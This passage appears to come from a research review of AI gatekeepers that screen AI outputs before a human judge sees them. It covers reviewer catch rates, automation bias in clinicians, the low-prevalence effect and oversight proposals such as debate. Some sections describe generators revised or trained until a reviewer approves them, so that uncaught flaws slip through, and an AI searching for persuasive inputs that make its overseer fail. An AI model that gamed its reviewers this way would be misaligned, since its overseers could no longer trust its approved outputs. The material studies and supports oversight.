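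Some of this overlap in errors may come from the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or cases on which the human raters disagreed. When the official answer is debatable, several judges can be marked wrong on the same case without sharing a blind spot.

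### What a second model adds

The most direct way to test whether a second model helps is to fix the number of reviews and change only the model that does them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Claude reviewed the work in new sessions, and so did three models from other developers.

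Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the planted errors (42.7%). Replacing one of them with a GPT-5.4 review raised the total to 85 (56.7%), but 65 errors still got past both reviewers. Individually, those two reviews found 37% and 43% of the errors, so they would have found about 64% together if their misses had been independent. They found fewer because they tended to miss the same errors, which is the positive covariance that Littlewood and colleagues described.

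It is less clear that the gain came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Of the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

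All the reviewers did poorly on missing functionality, the type of planted error closest to an omission. Song breaks down results by error type for four of them, which found 14% to 21% of missing-functionality errors and 35% to 58% of factual errors.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The answer key was in Korean, while many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The 56.7% is also the highest result among the possible pairings of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

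A larger benchmark supports the idea that error detection depends heavily on the choice of reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. The gap was similar in machine learning. Two smaller models specially trained to write reviews caught less than 3% in either field.

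Tools can matter as much as the model. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to fetch and read the papers that a manuscript cites. It caught 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have fetched the same papers but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models had enough knowledge of that literature to recognise many false citations without looking them up.

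Skepthical and Claude Code were also among the best reviewers in astrophysics, but they caught quite different errors. The correlation between the errors they caught was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for citations and numbers, where Claude Code did well by writing small programs to check the arithmetic. This suggests that an operator adding a second gatekeeper should give it different evidence or tools, not just a different model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of evidence or tools, since Skepthical combines models from three developers, but the result is more encouraging than those from the panels above, whose judges all had much the same material.

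### Catching more flaws by rejecting more of everything

A gatekeeper that rejects every output has a catch rate of 100%. Its catch rate therefore means little without its false-rejection rate. One simple measure of how well it tells flawed outputs from sound ones subtracts the second from the first:

J = catch rate − false-rejection rate

Rejecting everything, approving everything and rejecting at random all give a J of 0 on average. A perfect gatekeeper has a J of 1.

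Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, used this measure to study how much work a model should review at once. An AI agent had planned a series of actions in a retail system, such as refunds and exchanges. Each plan had a sound version, in which every action was correct, and a flawed version, in which the last action was wrong but the system would still accept it, for example an exchange for an item the customer had not asked for. The reviewing model received the last action alone, or the last two, three, five or eight together.

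| Actions reviewed together | Llama-3.3-70B: catch rate | Llama-3.3-70B: false rejections | Claude Opus 4.8: catch rate | Claude Opus 4.8: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Llama's catch rate is highest with eight actions, but its J is then only 0.035 because it rejects sound and flawed plans at almost the same rate. With two actions, its J is 0.602. Measured by J, all six models in the study did best with one or two actions, both in the retail system and in a second setting. Capability made a large difference for short reviews, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached a J of 0.953, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every plan with eight actions.

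Much of the trouble came from missing information. The model reviewed actions before they ran, so when it reviewed several together, it lacked the results of earlier steps, such as looking up an order. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama's J for eight actions rose from 0.035 to 0.490. An operator who batches work to reduce reviewing costs may therefore get more rejections and mistake them for better screening.

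A stricter reviewer can also be less useful when rejected work goes back for repair. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small Gemini model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then each accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions, and the Gemini model revised the rejected ones once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Correct answers after revision |
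|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

The Gemini model caught the most errors in its own work, but its rejections led to fewer repairs than those of gpt-oss-20b. It also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. This did little damage because the model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. In the other three cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Only the gain from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, and the difference between 64 and 58 could be due to chance.

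Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision should count for more than its catch rate, but that priority doesn't suit every gatekeeper that blocks outputs. Self-review would pass 41 answers, 7 of them wrong (17%), while the gpt-oss reviewer would pass 72, with 21 wrong (29%). J is about 0.51 for self-review and 0.54 for the gpt-oss reviewer, so the two were about equally good at telling right from wrong and differed mainly in how readily they objected. Self-review would suit an operator for whom a wrong answer is very harmful, and the gpt-oss reviewer would suit one who needs to keep good answers. The gpt-oss reviewer's figures include 16 reviews that the program could not read and counted as acceptances, so it may be somewhat stricter than it appears.

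The experiment also suggests that models don't always go easy on their own work. Jin and colleagues' models were too lenient towards their own answers, while the model in this experiment was often too harsh. Using the same model to produce and review outputs makes shared errors likely, but it doesn't determine how strict the reviewer will be.

### How much the instruction matters

The wording of a gatekeeper's instructions can change its strictness more than a change of model does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. A model proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Only 618 survived, about 265 of them distinct. At least one confirmed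 error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The figure was 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided.

Some of the errors were serious. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In another, the recording had garbled the patient's name, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

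Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, with a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute a proposed error whenever the model could defensibly do so. The new one was to keep any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

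| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction added 70 percentage points to the share of errors confirmed. Changing the model added 8, and using the second model and the tiebreaker alongside Claude added 1. The original instruction was "strict" about confirming errors, so it led to fewer flagged notes, not more. A doctor shown the confirmed errors as flags would see about one per note under the original arrangement and nine under the new instruction.

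Which instruction is better depends on what counts as a flaw, and clinicians' checks of samples did not settle the question. The clinicians upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, which supports the original instruction. But they also judged all 13 refuted errors they saw to be genuine, though these were drawn only from those the models had rated important. Either the original instruction discarded many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the samples can't show which explanation is right.

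The instruction also changed which kinds of error the models confirmed. They confirmed 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading with the original instruction and 88.5% with the new one. In the full audit, they most often confirmed errors that a reviewer could check by looking at the text. They confirmed 32.2% of the proposed wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 omissions that the models refuted, they refuted 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and the fact lists had failed on the same kind of case.

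More detailed instructions can also help a gatekeeper find more flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code either a one-sentence request or almost 6,000 words of instructions, with the same model and tools. Its catch rate in astrophysics rose from 28.8% with the short request to 61.0% with the long instructions. It wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' claims under the long instructions and none under the short request. The share of its objections to unaltered papers that were clearly false fell from 7.4% to 3.5%, so it was better at distinguishing real flaws from false ones, not just more willing to object.

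Zubeldia and colleagues also tested an intermediate prompt of 471 words, which named the kinds of error to look for, with brief examples, but left out the detailed procedures. In astrophysics, single models using it achieved, on average, most of the full instructions' gain in errors caught, but 17% to 27% of their objections to unaltered papers were clearly false, compared with 3% to 6% under those instructions. Most of the additional false objections concerned mathematics. But in machine learning, the shares of false objections were similar under the two prompts.

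### Approval of outputs made to satisfy the reviewer

All these catch rates are for outputs that the generator produced without regard to the gatekeeper. They stop applying if the generator keeps revising an output until the gatekeeper approves it, or if its developer trains it on the gatekeeper's verdicts. The gatekeeper then approves almost every output, sound or not, so the final judge learns less from its approval.

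In the first section's example, one review with a catch rate of 75% lowered the flaw rate of 100 code changes from 20% to about 6.5%. If each rejected change can come back up to four times, revision never removes the flaw, and each review is a fresh chance to catch it, a flawed change is eventually approved with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Practically all the sound changes pass, together with about 15 flawed ones, so 16% of the approved changes are flawed. The final judge sees the same approval as before, but the flaw rate is more than twice as high. Real revisions do remove some flaws, so this is close to a worst case.

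Jin and colleagues ran a loop of this kind for five rounds, with each model revising its answers based on its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong at the end but approved, and at most 6% ended up correct. The models accepted most of the wrong answers at the first check, and the later rounds raised the cumulative rate of false approval by another 9 to 15 percentage points.

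Training can have a similar effect without repeated reviews. If a developer rewards a generator for the gatekeeper's approval, the generator learns to avoid the flaws the gatekeeper catches. The reward doesn't discourage the flaws the gatekeeper misses, so these make up a growing share of those that remain. The generator may produce fewer flaws than before, but the gatekeeper will catch a smaller share of them, so a catch rate measured before training will overstate its current performance.

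Direct measurements of this effect in staged review are lacking, but comparisons between generators support it indirectly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had models judge answers from weaker and stronger generators. The weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, so their wrong answers were easy to reject. The stronger generators made fewer such errors, and the reviewing models found their wrong answers harder to detect.

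## What does a wrong AI output do to the person who sees it?

A wrong AI output that gets past the filter can lead the final decision-maker to make a mistake they would not have made alone. Medical researchers have studied this by giving clinicians wrong AI advice on cases with known answers.

### Wrong advice on scans and case notes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

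| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. These radiologists had over 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report by RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study.

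If final judges correct only 20% of wrong outputs, even a weak gatekeeper can help. By the rule given earlier, a gatekeeper that stops 20% of wrong outputs could not increase the number that these judges accept.

The experiment does not show how large the effect is in practice. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 mammograms is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The researchers also did not test how participants read the mammograms without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. Some of the 12 mammograms that the AI got wrong may simply have been hard to rate.

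Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did include an unaided reading. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Participants first answered alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and it gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence.

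| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right: alone, then with AI | Accuracy when the AI was wrong: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3%, then 57.3% | 59.0%, then 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5%, then 65.2% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |

Wrong advice lowered the students' scores by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. These figures are rough, because each participant saw only three examinations and many took part on a phone. The AI tended to make mistakes on examinations where people needed less help, since both groups had done better alone on those than on the ones it got right.

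Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave each of 21 clinicians the records of four real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined text describing behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision 0 times out of 4, and fully trained clinicians 4 times out of 6. When it was right, those in training made the right decision 11 times out of 16, and fully trained clinicians 9 times out of 16.

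Ten decisions about two children are too few to establish much. One of the cases also shows why a comparison without AI is necessary. The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in the child's record stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Four of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion decided wrongly despite that sentence, but so did three of the six who read the same record without the software. If only the first group had been studied, its errors would have looked like a clear case of automation bias.

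The clinicians were no less confident when the software was wrong than when it was right (an average of 1.40 vs. 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2). The trainees were more confident with the software than without it (1.15 vs. 0.70) but made the right decision less often (55% vs. 65%).

### Are less expert judges harmed more?

In all three studies, wrong advice harmed the less experienced group more. Dratsch and colleagues provide the best evidence, since the gap in the radiography study could be chance and the autism study is very small. But their moderately experienced radiologists did hardly better than the inexperienced ones, so some extra training may not be enough to protect a judge.

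Expertise reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. Inaccurate AI advice misled clinicians in an experiment on respiratory failure, and physicians in another experiment sent patients AI-drafted messages that contained errors. Training in AI does not fully protect physicians either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model on three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

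In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. An operator therefore can't assume that the final judge will be more critical of a mistaken output if a human specialist approved it instead of a model.

Less expert judges can also lose more when a gatekeeper removes good advice. In a study of brain scans described below, AI raised the share of aneurysms that inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%, while very experienced readers improved only from 94% to 97%. Whether to screen the advice depends on both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of good advice.

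The radiography results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a gatekeeper withholds some of the AI's diagnoses, and people then do as well as they did alone. Each wrong diagnosis withheld from a student adds 9.6 percentage points to the chance of a right answer, and each right one withheld takes away 13.0. With 9 wrong diagnoses for every 12 right ones, withholding helps students only if

catch rate / false-rejection rate > (12 × 13.0)/(9 × 9.6) ≈ 1.8

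For the qualified radiographers, the same calculation gives about 4.6. They lost less from wrong advice and gained slightly more from right advice, so a gatekeeper would have to be much more discriminating to help them. The inputs are uncertain, but the calculation shows why a gatekeeper that helps novices might make experts' decisions worse.

### Anchoring on a suggested answer

Anchoring happens when an answer seen early shifts a person's own judgement towards it, even if the person then examines the evidence. It should be strongest when the AI's answer comes first. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI system and once without. In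 the readings with AI, they had to look at the marks before the original images. Half the scans had at least one false mark.

The three inexperienced readers rated places that the AI had falsely marked as aneurysms. Without AI, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, they were certain in 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. Among the moderately experienced readers, the number of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. Among the very experienced readers, it stayed at 19.

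Most of the ratings that rose had been confident denials without the AI, so the false marks usually made readers doubt judgments they had been confident in. A gatekeeper that wrongly flags a sound output can create doubt about it in the same way.

Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite order, with the images before the marks, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from anchoring and how much from general trust in the system. A false mark may also change a radiologist's decision without changing what they believe. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences.

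### Searching less for other evidence

A person may also miss a flaw because they never look at the evidence that would reveal it, which eye tracking can detect directly. In a study that Sánchez summarises, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with the prompts, readers were less likely to look at these cancers and looked more briefly when they did.

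The AI had suggested nothing about these cancers, so the readers had no wrong answer to anchor on. They were professional screeners, so the result adds to the evidence that expertise does not fully protect people from AI errors. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

Saving time does not prove that a search has become too shallow. In the aneurysm study, all three groups read faster with AI. The very experienced readers took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154, but false marks had no measurable effect on their ratings. They may have cut unnecessary steps, whereas the screening readers stopped looking at places where there was a cancer.

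### Influence that lasts after the AI is gone

Repeated AI errors can teach people a wrong rule. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples, but was wrong about all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

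In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's answers misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without AI. On samples of the same kind, people who had used the AI still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. Those who had used the AI also leaned slightly towards its error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which it had never given advice.

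The effect was stronger in a third experiment. The error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after the researchers told participants that it was switched off. A second group worked without the AI first. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI appeared, so practising alone first did not protect them. About 81% of the participants in this experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers. The errors on samples with equal numbers of cells fit the second explanation better, because inattention alone would not push people towards the AI's answer.

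Warning people that an AI can be wrong reduces the errors they make with it but doesn't eliminate them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the affected samples while using it, compared with 29% for students who had read nothing about its accuracy. After the AI was removed, the rates were 7% and 19%, though this difference could be due to chance. In another of their experiments, people who had read a general warning still made more errors than people who had never had AI help. The researchers never told participants which answers had been wrong, so it remains unclear whether correcting specific answers would remove the AI's influence.

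The AI's errors in these experiments all followed one pattern. The flaws that remain after screening may also follow a pattern, because a gatekeeper tends to miss the same kinds of flaw repeatedly. A doctor who regularly approves AI notes that omit certain facts may come to think of such notes as complete and may write similar ones without the AI. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were students and online volunteers doing an artificial task.

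### Hearing one argument or two

An AI output often includes reasons for its answer but none against it. In debate, a proposal from AI safety research, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI system.

Participants chose between a true and a false statement on a technical subject that few of them knew, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They chose again after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy. That single copy argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The table combines both kinds of session, with counts calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues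 report.

| | One advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right beforehand | 41 (51%) | 38 (41%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right afterwards | 39 (49%) | 53 (58%) |
| Average confidence, before and after (0–100) | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

Of the people who were right at first, 44% gave up their answer after talking to one advisor, compared with 11% after a debate. People who were wrong at first corrected themselves at similar rates, 41% and 35%. The second argument therefore helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. The single advisor also raised confidence more, although accuracy did not improve.

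The comparison is limited because the advisor results combine true and false advice, so they don't isolate the effect of one argument for a wrong answer. The debate group also had more room to improve, and 42% of its members were still wrong at the end.

Debate did not reliably help when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but a small Gemma model's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Opposing arguments that help the final judge therefore may not help an AI gatekeeper.

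Flagging resembles a short debate, because the judge sees the output together with an objection to it. But one side in these debates always defended the truth. When the gatekeeper misses a flaw, it raises no objection to that flaw, and the judge sees only the argument for the wrong answer.

### Limiting what reaches the judge

Another proposal would protect the judge by showing them less. In *Security amplification* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an overseer who acts well on almost everything they see, but badly on a few unusual inputs, such as a very persuasive argument for doing something harmful. A capable AI system might find one of these inputs even if it would almost never come up by chance. Christiano therefore measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the overseer fail, and security amplification aims to make that harder.

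He suggests dividing a task among many copies of the overseer. Each copy sees only a small part, answers a small question about it, and may pass further questions to other copies. No copy reads the whole input, so none sees the whole of a long argument designed to manipulate its reader.

William Saunders developed the idea in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which explains Christiano's plan for training AI systems under the oversight of people who have AI assistants. He distinguished high-bandwidth oversight, in which an overseer can read a lot at once, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which each overseer receives only a very short message. Short messages make it more feasible to check in advance how an overseer will respond. For example, a 20-bit message has only about a million possible versions, so a computer could test a model trained to imitate the overseer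 on all of them, which would be impossible for a full page of text.

Keeping an AI's output short does not by itself protect the person who sees it. The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments gave only a single bit of information, "positive" or "negative", and this was enough to raise the error rate from 6% to 35%. The protection comes from knowing how the overseer responds to each message and correcting the bad responses beforehand. Vicente and Matute's experiments involved ordinary mistakes, whereas Christiano was mainly concerned with inputs that someone has searched for because they make the overseer fail.

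Low-bandwidth oversight deprives the overseer of context needed to judge well. A doctor who sees one sentence of a clinical note at a time can't notice that the note never mentions the patient's penicillin allergy, or that its first paragraph contradicts its last. Experts also recognise many problems by looking at the whole case, without being able to state a rule for each part, and they can't use that skill on fragments.

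Someone could try to make up for the loss by asking explicit questions, such as whether each important fact from the consultation appears in the note. Fox and colleagues' fact lists work this way, but they mostly failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Whoever divides up the task must foresee which connections between the parts will matter, and overseers who see only the parts are poorly placed to notice a missing connection.

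## Do people check less carefully when something has already been screened?

People who check something after a gatekeeper has screened it sometimes miss flaws they would otherwise have caught. Screening lowers the number of accepted flaws only if h′, the judge's catch rate after screening, stays above the break-even value. Most of the evidence comes from inspection and visual search, not from reviews of AI text. Checking less carefully can be reasonable, because a person has less reason to look for flaws when few remain.

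### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others saw the same pictures after a robot arm had apparently inspected the boards and marked defects in red. The researchers faked the robot's inspection and chose which defects it missed.

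The pictures contained 96 defects. The robot marked all 72 in the first three blocks of pictures, then missed 5 of the 24 in the last block. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects (85%), and people working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). Both groups faced the same five defects, so the difficulty of the defects the robot missed can't explain the lower rate.

The people who found fewer defects seemed to search as much as the others. Each picture stayed blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person viewed and for how long. Both groups viewed about 90% of the board, sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11, and reported high effort. Neither the area viewed nor the time spent differed significantly between the groups. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people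 working after the robot looked at the defects without noticing them, as pilots sometimes scan a display without noticing that the aircraft is in the wrong mode. If so, the time a final judge spends checking doesn't show an operator whether the judge is still paying attention.

The experiment is small and has several weaknesses. The tests of area and time left out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. Participants had signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reported p-value for the difference in catch rates, 0.029, fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

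Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people working alone. The researchers call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. The result suggests that screening by a person, like screening by a machine, can make the next checker less careful.

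Even so, the robot improved the result. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. People working after the robot missed 1.7 on average, assuming they kept its correct marks. They would have missed 0.8 if they had been as careful as the people working alone. Being less careful therefore led each of them to miss about one more defect, but they still missed about 17 fewer than people working alone. If a gatekeeper catches only 40% of flaws, a similar drop in care would offset much more of its benefit.

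### The low-prevalence effect

Social loafing is only one possible explanation. Another is what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, in which searchers are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. People working alone had defects to find in 21 of the 80 pictures in each block, while people working after the robot saw 240 pictures without an unmarked defect before the first one appeared. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, so in staged review it corresponds to the flaw rate.

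Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first studied the low prevalence effect in visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, where about 1% of all cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers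 missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though this difference could be chance. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. This would fit Cymek's participants, who apparently looked at defects without noticing them.

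Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

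The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most people who approve AI outputs get no such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and count more borderline items as bad when bad items become rare. A judge who rarely sees a serious flaw might therefore start rejecting outputs for trivial ones.

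A good gatekeeper makes flaws rare among the letters it passes. If 100 of 1,000 letters are flawed, a gatekeeper that stops 90 of them and 45 sound letters leaves a flaw rate of 1.2%. The weaker gatekeeper in the earlier example, which stopped 40 of the flawed letters, leaves 6.6%. It is uncertain how much a fall from 10% to 1.2% would affect a judge, because every comparison that Caruso and colleagues included started from a prevalence of 40% to 60%.

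A gatekeeper that stops flawed outputs probably still helps, even if the judge misses a larger share of flaws because they are rarer. Suppose the judge's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, as the radiologists' did. The judge would still accept fewer flawed outputs if the gatekeeper stopped more than 60% of flaws. To cut the flaw rate from 50% to about 1%, as in the mammography study, the gatekeeper would have to stop about 99% of flaws, well above that threshold. The greater danger is that the judge will believe flaws are rare when they are not.

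### The implied truth effect

The absence of a warning can create that belief. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the unmarked false headlines more believable. In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw six of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning was a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines.

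| | No warnings on any headline | Unmarked, when others had warnings | Marked with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines: accuracy rating (0 to 1) | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.187 |
| True headlines: accuracy rating (0 to 1) | 0.530 | 0.542 | – |
| False headlines: would consider sharing | 29.8% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| True headlines: would consider sharing | 40.9% | 44.5% | – |

The effect on accuracy ratings was only about one hundredth of the scale. The effect on sharing was larger, probably in part because the stamp was harder to overlook. In both studies, the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the direct effect of the warnings.

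Whether warnings do more good than harm then depends on how many false items carry one. If fact-checkers mark a share s of the false headlines, the sharing rates in the table imply that people would consider sharing

16.1% × s + 36.2% × (1 − s)

of them. This is below the original 29.8% only if s is above about 32%. The same arithmetic applies to a gatekeeper that flags flaws instead of stopping them. If it catches few flaws, the reassurance it gives about unmarked outputs can outweigh the benefit of its flags.

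People trusted unmarked headlines more because many assumed that someone had verified them. In the second study, 38.3% said so, even though the researchers had explained that unmarked headlines might not have been checked. In another group, most true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp. Only 16.0% of that group thought unmarked headlines had passed a check, and the share of unmarked false headlines they would consider sharing fell to 26.9%, slightly below the rate without any warnings. Marking verified items helps when a gatekeeper checks only some outputs. When it checks all of them, every unmarked output has in fact passed, and the judge's mistake is to overestimate how reliable that makes it.

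The second study found the same effect as the first using a different warning and question, but some experiments with warning tags have not found it. Both studies also used online volunteers and hypothetical choices. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes other measures against misinformation that made people more suspicious of authentic information. Depending on the setting, flags may therefore lower trust in sound outputs or raise trust in flawed ones.

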